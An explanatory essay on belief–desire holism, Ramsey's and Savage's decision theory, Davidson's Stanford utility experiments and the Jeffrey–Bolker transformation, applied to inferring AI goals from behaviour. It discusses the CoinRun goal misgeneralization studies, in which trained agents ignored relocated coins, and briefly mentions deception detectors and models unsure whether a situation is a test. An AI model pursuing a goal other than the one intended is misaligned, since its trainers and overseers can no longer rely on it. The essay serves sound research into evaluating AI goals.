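# Belief–desire holism and radical interpretation applied to AI goal attribution

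## Why one action fits many combinations of belief and desire

Belief–desire holism is the view in the philosophy of mind that no one can assign a belief or a desire to an agent in isolation, because each affects action only in combination with other beliefs and desires. A man who opens an umbrella may think it is raining and want to stay dry, or he may see that the sun is out and want some shade. Radical interpretation is the task of working out an agent's beliefs, desires and meanings without knowing any of them in advance. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in the 1920s how an observer might infer beliefs and desires together from choices, and the American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis took up the wider task in the 1970s. All three had human beings in mind, but the problem has since come up for AI systems, because their developers want to know what goals training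 has produced and must often judge from behaviour.

### The CoinRun experiments

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well game-playing programs perform on levels they have not encountered before. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. Only reaching the coin earns a reward, and a level ends when the character reaches the coin, dies or has used 1,000 time steps.

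Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers automatically, here to raise the reward the program collects, and nobody writes a goal into the network. At each step, these networks received the screen image and chose a move. They trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

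The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places and tested the networks without further training. The networks still got past the obstacles competently, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded.

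*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a separate replication, and Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured it in *CoinRun*. Their agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. This was only slightly more than the 55.50% scored by a program that just moves and jumps rightwards at random, because many of the coins lay in the way. In one level the trained agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

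The obvious reading is that the agent wants to reach the end of the level and never cared about coins. Another is that it wants the coin but is wrong about where the coin is, or about what a coin is. Throughout training, the rewarded object was at the far right beside a wall, so the network might not count a gold disc halfway along the level as the same thing. Langosco and colleagues use both descriptions. They write in their introduction that such an agent might not recognise the coin in a new position, and in their results that it has learned to move right.

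The researchers tried to narrow the possibilities by making the end wall permeable in one test. The agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. They took this to show that it aims to move right rather than to reach the wall. This inference is good if the agent has accurate beliefs, but an agent that wants the coin and is convinced that the coin is always further to the right would also walk through the wall.

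Another test examined the critic, a second part of the network that estimates future reward during training. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This could be because the network has no desire for coins, or because it does not believe that the pictured object gives reward. The agent's moves also did not match the critic's estimates, which peaked just before the permeable wall, while the agent continued past it.

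### Two doors and two agents

A smaller case makes the structure of the problem easier to see, but it requires some definitions. A belief is a state that is supposed to fit the world, and a desire is a state that the world is supposed to come to fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is true if the world is the way the agent believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the agent desires. Both come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, treated as a probability. A utility is a number for how strongly an agent wants an outcome, and it is negative for outcomes the agent wants to avoid. An attribution assigns beliefs and desires to an agent to explain and predict what it does.

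The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the action will lead to it:

EU(action) = Σ credence(outcome, given the action) × utility(outcome)

Under the usual idealisation, an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its policy is the rule that gives its action in every situation, including those it never meets.

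Suppose there are two closed doors with food behind exactly one of them, and an agent opens the left door. Finding nothing has a utility of 0. A *seeker* values food at +1 and has a credence of 0.9 that the food is on the left. An *avoider* values food at −1, perhaps because the food is poisonous to it, and has a credence of 0.1 that the food is on the left.

| | Utility of food | Credence in "food on the left" | EU of left door | EU of right door |
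|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | +1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Avoider | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |

The food-seeker and the food-avoider both go left, and both prefer the left door by 0.8, so an observer could not tell them apart even by measuring the strength of their preference. In general, if *u* is the utility of food and *p* the credence that it is on the left, the expected utility of the left door exceeds that of the right by *u*(2*p* − 1). This difference stays the same if we flip the sign of *u* and replace *p* with 1 − *p*, so for every agent that seeks food, there is a possible agent that avoids it and has the same preference between the doors.

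The observer does learn something about the combination of belief and desire. Going left rules out an agent that likes food and thinks it is probably on the right, as well as one that dislikes food and thinks it is probably on the left. An assumption about either the belief or the desire therefore lets the observer infer the other, at least roughly, because an agent that goes left likes food if and only if its credence that the food is on the left is above one half.

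Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, describes the same situation for people who choose between gambles. An observer who assumes that a person's credences match the actual frequencies of events can infer from the person's choices what he values. If the observer assumes instead that the person values money in proportion to its amount, she can infer his credences. Davidson objects that nothing justifies either assumption in advance. Ramsey's procedure tries to avoid both by starting from a specially chosen kind of gamble.

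The formal definition of goal misgeneralization assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. Armstrong and colleagues write *R* for the reward the trainers intended (get the coin) and *R′* for a rival (get to the right-hand end). The agent misgeneralizes if its policy matches the best policies for both *R* and *R′* in the training levels, but matches only the best policy for *R′* in the new ones. An agent follows the best policy for *R* if it wants the coin and makes no mistakes about it. An agent that wants the coin but looks in the wrong place does not follow that policy, so under the definition it is pursuing *R′*. This is a reasonable convention for an engineer who needs to label a failure, but it identifies what the network wants only given the assumption about its beliefs.

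### What belief–desire holism claims

Repeating the same observation doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If an observer watches the agent open the left door a thousand times in the same circumstances, the seeker and avoider hypotheses still explain its behavior equally well. Observing different choices in different circumstances can help a great deal, and how much it can help is a mathematical question. But every choice depends on both beliefs and desires, so no choice reveals either one alone.

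Philosophers learned this partly from the failure of behaviourism, the theory that mental states are nothing more than dispositions to behave. Suppose a behaviourist proposes that someone believes there is life on Mars if he is disposed to say so when asked. The definition fails for a person who wants to keep his opinion to himself. Adding "provided he wants to tell" repairs it, but then the definition of a belief mentions a desire, and a definition of that desire will have to mention beliefs. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, traces this charge of circularity to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1957. He thinks it shows that the link with desire is part of what a belief is, not just that the definitions need repair. The standard remedy, which Lewis introduced in 1972, is to define all these states together by the pattern of causes and effects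 they jointly form.

The best-known statement of the holist position is in Davidson's 1970 essay *Mental Events*. "There is no assigning beliefs to a person one by one", he writes, whether from speech, choices or any other local sign. He also holds the stronger thesis that what a belief is about derives from its place in the pattern of the agent's other attitudes. He thinks this takes the holism of beliefs and desires further than that of measuring length, where each measurement relies on a whole theory of length and also tests it.

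That stronger thesis is open to dispute, and it is easy to move to it from the weaker one without noticing. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, distinguishes several doctrines called holism. Meaning holism is the view that what each expression in a language means depends on what every other expression in it means. Content holism is about thoughts, and in its extreme form it is the view that the content of every thought of a given kind depends on the contents of all the person's other thoughts of that kind. If so, two people could share one such thought only if they shared them all, and nobody could change his mind about one thing while still believing the rest. Ludwig argues that the extreme form contradicts itself.

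Ludwig treats the claim that action depends on many attitudes at once as a separate matter. He says it is true simply because, for any set of attitudes that would lead to one action, we can imagine adding others that would lead to a different action. In his view, this places no limit on which attitudes a person can have together. He also denies that judging an interpretation as a whole against the evidence shows anything about content, since astronomers judge theories of comets in the same way. Belief–desire holism, as defined at the start, requires only that action depends on many attitudes at once, which Ludwig grants. The seeker and the avoider can mean exactly the same thing by "food" and give different credences to the same thought, that the food is on the left, and it is still difficult to tell them apart.

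People rarely notice the difficulty in daily life because they already know a good deal about either the beliefs or the desires involved. In Davidson's example, a man stamps on his own hat, believing it is his rival's. We don't conclude that he wanted to ruin his own hat, because people rarely want that. Observers of animals can also start from drives that are hardly in doubt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, list feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, and point out that an observer who knows these drives can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. They treat belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing two often allows a good guess at the third. With language models, they think an observer is often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, and so has only the actions to work from.

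### Competence as a third unknown

The calculation with the doors also assumed that both agents choose well. Without that assumption, more candidates fit the action. A *bungler* dislikes food, is 0.9 confident that the food is on the left, and has a fault in its decision-making that makes it take the worse option. The left door is worth −0.9 to it and the right door −0.1, so it goes left as well. Though a fault this regular may seem contrived, ordinary slips and short-sightedness raise the same question on a smaller scale. When an agent fails to get something, it may have had a false belief, it may not have wanted the thing, or it may have planned or acted badly.

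In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the trained agent stays near the left-hand side and never approaches a coin that has monsters close by. Armstrong and colleagues explain this by the agent's goal of getting past the monsters and going right, which is dangerous. They say an agent that wanted the coin could jump straight to it and finish the level before the monsters arrived. They may well be right, but an agent that wanted the coin would also stay put if it overestimated the monsters' reach or could not time the jump.

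Langosco and colleagues build competence into their definition by requiring that the agent still act in a goal-directed way. They tested this on paths across a 20-by-20 grid, asking whether an agent heading for some square explained a path better than a fixed rule that turns observations into moves. The probability that a path was the work of an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 for paths that began at an unfamiliar square and wandered at random. On the grid, the test convincingly separates a capable agent with an odd goal from an incapable one. The calculation leaves out capable agents with odd beliefs, because every candidate agent in it knows the way to the square it wants.

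The choice between the readings matters because the agents act differently once their beliefs are accurate. If the seeker and the avoider both learn that the food is on the left, the seeker still goes left, but the avoider switches to the right. Similarly, an agent that wants the coin should turn back once it learns where the coin is, whereas one that wants to reach the end of the level will use any better information to get there.

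This test is hard to carry out with the CoinRun networks. The coin was already on the screen and the networks do not learn while they play, so the experimenters could not inform them of anything and could only train them differently. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and in *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues gave an agent further training on the new levels, using a reward function that their algorithm had proposed and that a person could pick from two candidates. The agent got the coin 71.70% of the time and went back for it in the level where the earlier agent had kept jumping at the wall. It behaved as one would expect a coin-seeker with accurate beliefs to behave. But rewarding a network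 for reaching coins may teach it what a coin is or make it want coins for the first time, and the improved score fits either explanation.

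## Ramsey's method of measuring belief and desire together

Frank Ramsey wrote the essay "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it appeared in 1931, a year after his death. He wanted to know what it means to believe something to a degree of, for example, two thirds, and how to measure that degree. He proposed that the degree of a belief is, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that it is the strength of the feeling that goes with the belief, because people often feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of.

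The traditional way to measure how strongly a person believes something is to offer him bets and find the lowest odds he will take. Ramsey thought this method was basically sound but too narrow and inexact. An extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many, so the odds a person accepts depend on what money is worth to him as well as on what he believes. He may also enjoy or dislike gambling, and the offer of a bet may itself change his opinion.

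Ramsey therefore began from a simple psychological theory, that people do what they think most likely to get them what they want. He thought it useful though not strictly true, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics. In its exact form, the theory is that people maximise expected utility. Both their credences and their utilities are unknown at the start, and Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, sets out in modern notation how Ramsey proposed to find both.

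### From a bet and its reverse to a scale

The procedure starts with what Ramsey called an ethically neutral proposition. A proposition is ethically neutral for a person if he never cares, for its own sake, whether it is true, so two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally good to him. "Ethically" has nothing to do with morals here. For most people, one example is the proposition that a certain tree has an even number of leaves. The proposition that it will rain is not neutral for someone planning a picnic.

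Ramsey then looks for a neutral proposition *p* that the person believes to degree 1/2. Take two outcomes *a* and *b*, and suppose he prefers one to the other. Offer him a choice between a bet that gives *a* if *p* is true and *b* if it is false, and the reverse bet, which gives *b* if *p* is true and *a* if it is false. If he is indifferent between the two bets, and *s* is his credence in *p*, then

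s × u(a) + (1 − s) × u(b) = s × u(b) + (1 − s) × u(a)

This simplifies to (2*s* − 1)(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)) = 0. The two outcomes differ in utility, so *s* must be 1/2. We don't need to know which outcome he prefers or by how much.

The choice between the two doors depended on the product *u*(2*p* − 1), which was the same for the food-seeker and the food-avoider. If an agent is indifferent between the doors, the product is zero, so *p* must be 1/2 unless *u* is zero. The sign of *u* can then be found from a choice between certain outcomes, because the food-seeker would choose food over nothing and the food-avoider would choose nothing over food. The observer at the doors could not offer them this choice, since each agent had its own opinion about where the food was.

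Once the experimenter has a neutral proposition with a credence of 1/2, she can use it to compare differences in utility. Suppose the person is indifferent between a bet that gives *a* if *p* and *d* if not, and a bet that gives *b* if *p* and *c* if not. All four outcomes have the same weight of 1/2, so *u*(*a*) + *u*(*d*) = *u*(*b*) + *u*(*c*), and therefore

u(a) − u(b) = c's utility minus d's, or u(c) − u(d)

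The step from *b* up to *a* is as large as the step from *d* up to *c*. The experimenter can build a scale by finding many equal steps, much as one can mark a ruler by laying the same short stick end to end. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

### From the scale to every other credence

The scale now makes it possible to measure credences other than 1/2. Let *p* be any proposition, and suppose the person is indifferent between getting *c* for certain and a bet that gives *a* if *p* is true and *b* if it is false. Then *u*(*c*) = *s* × *u*(*a*) + (1 − *s*) × *u*(*b*), and solving for *s* gives

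credence in p = (u(c) − u(b)) / (u(a) − u(b))

If *u*(*a*) = 10, *u*(*b*) = 0 and *u*(*c*) = 7, his credence in *p* is 7/10. The arbitrary choice of zero and unit doesn't affect this result. If we double every utility and add 5, the three numbers become 25, 5 and 19, and the ratio is (19 − 5)/(25 − 5) = 14/20, which is still 0.7.

The proposition need not be neutral at this stage, but if it isn't, the description of each outcome must include whether the proposition is true. For the person with the picnic, ten pounds on a rainy day and ten pounds on a dry day are different outcomes, so the experimenter has to place each on the scale separately.

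The bet can also be an ordinary choice. Ramsey's example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road but isn't sure. He sees a man across the fields and can walk over to ask. Suppose that arriving at the right place is worth 10 to him, arriving at the wrong place is worth 0, and the longest detour he would make to ask reduces the value of the trip by 3. Asking gets him to the right place for certain at a net value of 7, and he is indifferent between that and taking his chances on the road. So his credence that it is the right road is 0.7. If he were surer, he would only make a shorter detour.

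Ramsey stated axioms for preferences under which the measurement works, and showed that credences measured this way must obey the laws of probability. A representation theorem shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. Ramsey only sketched his proof of such a theorem. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls it somewhat incomplete and offers a new theorem that does not use neutral propositions.

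### What the method presupposes, and what Savage changed

Ramsey's method works only if the following hold:

- **The agent's preferences are coherent.** If it prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it must prefer *a* to *c*. The formula must also give the same credence in *p* whichever outcomes the experimenter uses as stakes.
- **There is a neutral proposition that the agent believes to degree 1/2.** Ramsey made this his first axiom, and as Suppes points out, he gave no sustained argument for it. There must also be enough outcomes of different values to fill in the scale.
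- **The agent understands each option as the experimenter does.** When she offers "*a* if *p*, *b* if not", the agent must take itself to be choosing exactly that. This is not one of Ramsey's axioms, because the axioms are about preferences between options and so take it for granted what the options are.

The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known successor to Ramsey's theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In Savage's theory, an agent chooses between acts, which are rules that give an outcome for every state the world might be in. In outline, his axioms require that the agent can rank all acts consistently; that when two acts have the same outcome in some states, only the other states affect the choice between them; that the agent ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state; that the prize does not affect which of two events it would rather bet on; and that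 it prefers at least one outcome to another. There are also two more technical axioms. One requires that the states can be divided into events as improbable as one likes, and the other extends the theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

Savage finds credences first and utilities second, the reverse of Ramsey's order. An agent that would rather win a prize if *A* happens than win the same prize if *B* happens thinks *A* more probable. Savage turns these comparisons into numbers by dividing the states ever more finely, so he doesn't need a special proposition with a credence of 1/2. In this respect he relaxes Ramsey's second presupposition, but he also requires that an outcome be worth the same in every state, a kind of neutrality that applies to all events at once. An umbrella fails this test because it is worth more in the rain, so the outcome would have to be something like "staying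 dry". Savage keeps the full demand for coherent preferences and the assumption that the agent and the theorist agree about what outcome each act has in each state.

### The Stanford experiments

Lepore and Ludwig (2004), in *Donald Davidson*, report that Davidson discovered a way to identify utilities and credences without presupposing either, and then found that Ramsey had anticipated him. He tested the method at Stanford in the spring of 1954 with the philosopher Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel.

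An earlier experiment at Harvard had measured what money was worth to people who gambled on poker dice. According to Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, its design assumed that the players' credences matched the true odds. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) wanted to avoid both this assumption and the assumption that people value money in proportion to its amount.

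The subjects were nineteen male students who had come to do dull jobs such as stapling for a dollar an hour. Each agreed instead to gamble for two hours with his two dollars in wages. In the basic game, the student chose between two gambles on the same event. For example, one gamble might win him 5 cents or lose him 10, while the other might win him 16 cents or lose him 22.

The experimenters first needed an event with a credence of 1/2, which was surprisingly hard to find. They tried a coin, odd and even numbers on a die, and whether two coins would match, and each time most people preferred to bet on one side. Someone who prefers to bet on heads may think heads is more likely, or may just enjoy winning on heads. Finally, the experimenters had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, because earlier research had found that people have almost no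 associations with such syllables. This worked for all nineteen students. When the two sides of a bet differed by a single cent, each student took the better offer, whichever syllable it was on.

The experimenters also had to keep the outcomes of the gambles from affecting the students' beliefs and choices. After the same syllable came up three times in a row, most students temporarily thought it less likely, and a run of wins or losses also altered their choices. So the experimenters rotated three dice with different syllables and, after the opening round, had each student make all his choices before rolling for any of them.

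They then built the scale. They set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and of winning 6 cents at +1, and looked for a loss *c* such that the student was indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing *c*. The equation is ½ × 1 + ½ × *u*(*c*) = −1, so *u*(*c*) = −3. Further bets located the amounts with utilities of +3, −5 and +5. The results for one student, to within a few cents, were as follows:

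| Utility | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | lose 15–18¢ | lose 10–11¢ | lose 4¢ | win 6¢ | win 11–12¢ | win 14–18¢ |
| Someone who values money in proportion to its amount | lose 24¢ | lose 14¢ | lose 4¢ | win 6¢ | win 16¢ | win 26¢ |

Any set of answers up to this point would have produced some numbers, so the experimenters made further offers to test whether the numbers were consistent. For instance, an even chance of the outcomes worth +1 and −5 should be as good as an even chance of those worth −1 and −3, since both pairs add to −4. Fifteen of the nineteen students passed all the checks, and twelve of the fifteen did not value money in proportion to its amount. Of the four who failed, two had not wanted to gamble with their pay, and the other two were tense and asked for advice.

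The procedure made the fifteen successes more likely. The first step compares a gamble with a certain loss, so a taste for gambling would distort it. When the first check failed, Davidson and colleagues shifted *c* by a cent and tried again, and they did this for a third of the students. Later checks could still have failed, but the experimenters left out the other tests that involved a certain outcome.

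Seven students then bet on a four-sided die so that the experimenters could measure their credence that a given side would come up. A student with a credence of 1/4 should be indifferent between a bet worth +3 if that side comes up and −1 otherwise, and a bet worth −3 if it comes up and +1 otherwise, because both have an expected utility of 0. The experimenters measured each student's credence with three sets of stakes. For five students, the three results were compatible, and the credences averaged about 0.21, below the true probability of 0.25. For the other two, no single credence fitted all three sets of stakes. The experimenters regarded this part as mainly an illustration of the method.

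Eight students came back days or weeks later for a second measurement of their utilities, and two of them for a third. Of 48 comparisons between sessions, 42 were consistent with no change. Four of the six exceptions came from one man, a foreign student who had some difficulty with English. In his first session, the loss with a utility of −5 was between 24 and 29 cents, and in his second, it was between 8 and 14. Davidson and colleagues thought his English might have affected his choices, in which case his measured utilities might have changed without any change in what he wanted.

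*Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) reports a second, less successful experiment, which extended the method to outcomes other than money. According to Moscati, seven music students chose between gambles for classical records, and many of their choices were intransitive, meaning that a student might choose *A* over *B*, *B* over *C*, and then *C* over *A*. Moscati thinks most of the students probably found the records too similar. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) started from the observation that people sometimes choose differently when they face the same options again.

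### What Davidson learned about options

Davidson later thought that the experiments had taken the hardest part for granted. Pol-Vincent Harnay and Pétronille Rème trace this change of mind in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017). An experimenter has to describe complicated gambles in words, and in 1974 Davidson asked how she could tell what her subject took the words to mean. He credited the psychologist Ward Edwards with naming this the presentation problem. Edwards had suggested that people's choices might depend on the wording of a bet, such as whether the gain or the loss comes first.

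Davidson also concluded that decision theory can be tested only together with a rule for what counts as a preference. In 1976 he recalled that he and his colleagues had equated preferring an option with a certain kind of behaviour, and that this made the theory "eminently testable, and palpably false". A defender of the theory could reply that the students had coherent preferences between the options as they understood them. A music student whose choices seem circular may think of record *A* as the better performance when it is next to *B*, and as the one he already half knows when it is next to *C*. If these count as different options, his preferences are not circular. But if the experimenter may redescribe options whenever she likes, no choices will count against the theory. She needs some independent limit on how to describe what the agent thinks it is choosing.

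For human subjects, Davidson's answer was to work out what a person means, believes and wants together, which made interpreting speech part of the problem. This was easier with the Stanford students because nearly all of them spoke the experimenters' language and had handled money all their lives.

### Offering a bet to a trained agent

An experimenter can't explain a bet to a game-playing network such as those trained on CoinRun, so the bet would have to be part of the level. For example, the level might have two paths and a lamp that turns red or green at random. The upper path leads to a coin if the lamp turns red and to an empty room if it turns green, and the lower path does the reverse. Ramsey's crossroads suggests another design, in which the network can take a detour to a spot where it can see where the coin is. How long a detour it will take would be evidence of how uncertain it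 is about the coin's location.

Some of this is easier with a neural network than it was with people at Stanford. An experimenter can restore a network to exactly the same state and run it ten thousand times, so neither boredom nor earlier wins and losses affect its choices. She can swap the colours to see whether the network favours one of them, as Davidson and colleagues did with syllables. She can also check thousands of choices for coherence, though the network may fail either test.

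Checking whether the network takes the options to be what they are is much harder. It has never met a lamp that determines where a path leads, so it may ignore the lamp. If it does, it will be indifferent between the bet and its reverse, which Ramsey's method takes to show a credence of 1/2. She could catch this particular error by varying the stakes, because a network that ignores the lamp will also fail to respond when one colour comes to offer a much better prize. She could train the network on such levels until it does respond, but the training might change what it wants or believes, as retraining may have done with the CoinRun agents.

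Consistent misunderstandings are worse, because they can pass every test of coherence. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in *p* but always reverses the two branches of a bet, treating "*a* if *p*, *b* if not" as "*b* if *p*, *a* if not". With *u*(*a*) = 10 and *u*(*b*) = 0, it values the bet at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it is indifferent between the bet and a certain outcome worth 3. Ramsey's formula then gives a credence of 0.3, and it gives the same result for all other stakes. The neutral proposition doesn't reveal the error either, because reversing a bet with even chances leaves its value unchanged.

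The experimenter can describe the bet to a language model in words, and researchers have tested whether such models' answers are coherent. But a model offered ten dollars usually receives nothing, whichever option it picks. Moscati recounts that in 1942 the economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis objected to similar experiments on people because they thought answers about imaginary goods were no substitute for real choices. The experimenter could instead let the model's choice determine something real, such as which task it does next. She would still need to know whether the model believes her and what it thinks the tasks are. She can ask it to restate the offer in its own words, but then she has to interpret the reply.

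## Combinations of belief and desire that no choice can tell apart

Suppose the experimenter has solved these problems. Her agent understands every bet as she does, its preferences are coherent, and she can watch it choose for as long as she likes. Agents with different beliefs and desires could still make all the same choices. If she can assume that the agent is rational, she can at least infer much of what it prefers from its choices, but without that assumption its choices are compatible with any desires.

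### Utilities that depend on the state

Suppose the agent in the earlier game level, where the colour of a lamp determines which path leads to a coin, picks a path before the lamp lights up. An *even* agent has a credence of 0.5 in each colour and values a coin equally under both. A *skewed* agent has a credence of 0.8 in red and 0.2 in green. Whatever the even agent values at *u*, the skewed agent values at *u*/1.6 if the lamp is red and at 2.5*u* if it is green.

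| Option, with its value to the even agent | EU for the even agent | EU for the skewed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Upper path: 8 if red, 0 if green | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 |
| Lower path: 0 if red, 8 if green | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| A third path: 6 if red, 4 if green | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 | 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 |

The two agents will agree about every other bet on the lamp, because 0.8/1.6 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. Expected utility depends only on the product of credence and utility in each state, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general rule. To replace an agent's credence *p* in a state with *q*, we multiply all its utilities in that state by *p*/*q*. The new credences can be very far from the old ones. An agent that is 0.99 sure of red would make the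 same choices as the even agent if its utilities were about half as large under red and 50 times as large under green.

Economists call such utilities state-dependent, and they are common. Money, for example, may be worth less to someone too ill to spend it.

Savage's axioms do not exclude the skewed agent, because they constrain only preferences, and the skewed agent has the same preferences as the even one. The skewed agent satisfies even the axiom that requires an agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, since multiplying all the utilities in a state by 2.5 does not change their order. Savage's theorem yields a single set of credences only because it assumes that utilities are the same in every state. If the experimenter relies on it, she will conclude that the skewed agent has a credence of 0.5 in red.

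Ramsey's method could tell the two agents apart if an interpreter could find out how much each of them values a coin under a red lamp compared with a coin under a green one. The interpreter would need bets in which some neutral event determines the colour of the lamp. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that many such bets are causally impossible. For example, a coin toss can't determine tomorrow's weather.

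In a video game, she can build them, for example by putting a coin on each path and adding a switch that sets the lamp. The even agent would have no reason to touch the switch, but the skewed agent would turn the lamp green because a coin is worth four times as much to it under green light. An agent that simply liked green light would do the same, so she should also offer the switch in levels without coins.

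Other states are beyond the experimenter's control, such as whether a language model's situation is real or a test. One model that is unsure might think the situation is probably real. Another might think it is probably a test but care much more about what happens if it is real. The experimenter can't let either model choose whether the situation is real, and the two could make the same choices about everything else.

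### Jeffrey's theory and the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey did without impossible bets in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, as Broome explains, credences, utilities and preferences all apply to propositions. The utility of a proposition *A*, written V(*A*), is roughly how welcome the news would be that *A* is true. If *A* can come true in two ways, *A*₁ and *A*₂, then

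V(A) = P(A₁ given A) × V(A₁) + P(A₂ given A) × V(A₂)

where P is the agent's credence. One of Broome's examples is a refreshing swim with friends, during which the swimmer may get cramp. If she thinks the chance of cramp is 0.1, and a swim with cramp is worth −10 to her and one without it 5, the swim is worth 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. The swim with cramp divides further, according to whether she drowns, and so on without end. No proposition has a utility that is independent of what the agent believes.

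Ethan Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) states a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory and another theorem on how far preferences determine credences and utilities. One of its axioms is that if *A* and *B* cannot both be true, "*A* or *B*" must fall between them in the agent's ranking. A second axiom concerns a test for equal credence. Suppose the agent is indifferent between *A* and *B*, both worth 0, and has a credence of 0.2 in a better proposition *C*, worth 10. If its credence in *A* is also 0.2, "*A* or *C*" is worth 5. If its credence in *B* is 0.6, "*B* or *C*" is worth only 2.5. The agent's preference for "*A* or *C*" therefore shows that it thinks *A* less likely than *B*. The axiom requires that if the test shows *A* and *B* to be equally likely with one *C*, it does so with any other *C* the observer uses.

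The test works only for propositions that the agent values equally. Its preferences constrain its credences in the others much less, and Bolker's uniqueness theorem states exactly how much less. The following transformation turns one agent into another with the same preferences:

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

The four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* must meet three conditions:

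- *ad* − *bc* > 0, so that V′ is higher wherever V is higher.
- *c*V(*T*) + *d* = 1, where *T* is a proposition that is bound to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't". This keeps the agent's credence in *T* at 1.
- *c*V(*A*) + *d* > 0 for every proposition *A*, so that every credence stays positive.

Let *X* be the proposition that it will be sunny tomorrow. The agent's credence in it is 0.5, and V(*X*) = 1 and V(not-*X*) = −1, so V(*T*) = 0. If *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, the results are as follows:

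| Proposition | P | V | 0.5V + 1 | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (sunny) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| T (sunny or not) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not-X (not sunny) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 |

The new numbers are consistent, since 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0, which is V′(*T*). Both agents rank sun above *T* and *T* above no sun. The second agent is more confident of sun than the first, but sunshine would please it less and a dull day would upset it more.

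The range of the agent's utilities limits how far its credences can move. In this example, *c* can be 0.5 only if every proposition has a utility above −2, because 0.5V + 1 must be positive. If all the agent's utilities lie between −1 and 1, its credence in sun can be anything between 0 and 1, depending on *c*. But if its utilities run from −10 to 10, *c* must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and its credence in sun stays between 0.45 and 0.55.

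If the agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit, *c* must be 0. The credences are then unique, and only the zero and unit of the utilities are arbitrary, as in Ramsey's theory. Broome finds it hard to say what preferences an agent must have for its utilities to be unlimited in this way. It is not enough that for every proposition there is a better one and a worse one. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions that adding the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more probable can also make the credences unique. An observer who has only the agent's choices doesn't have those judgements.

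The transformation never reverses a preference, so it could not turn the food-seeker at the two doors into the food-avoider. Those agents were hard to tell apart because the observer saw only their choice of door, whereas Jeffrey's theory starts from a complete ranking of propositions. An agent can't choose between most of these propositions, since it has no control over, for example, whether tomorrow will be sunny.

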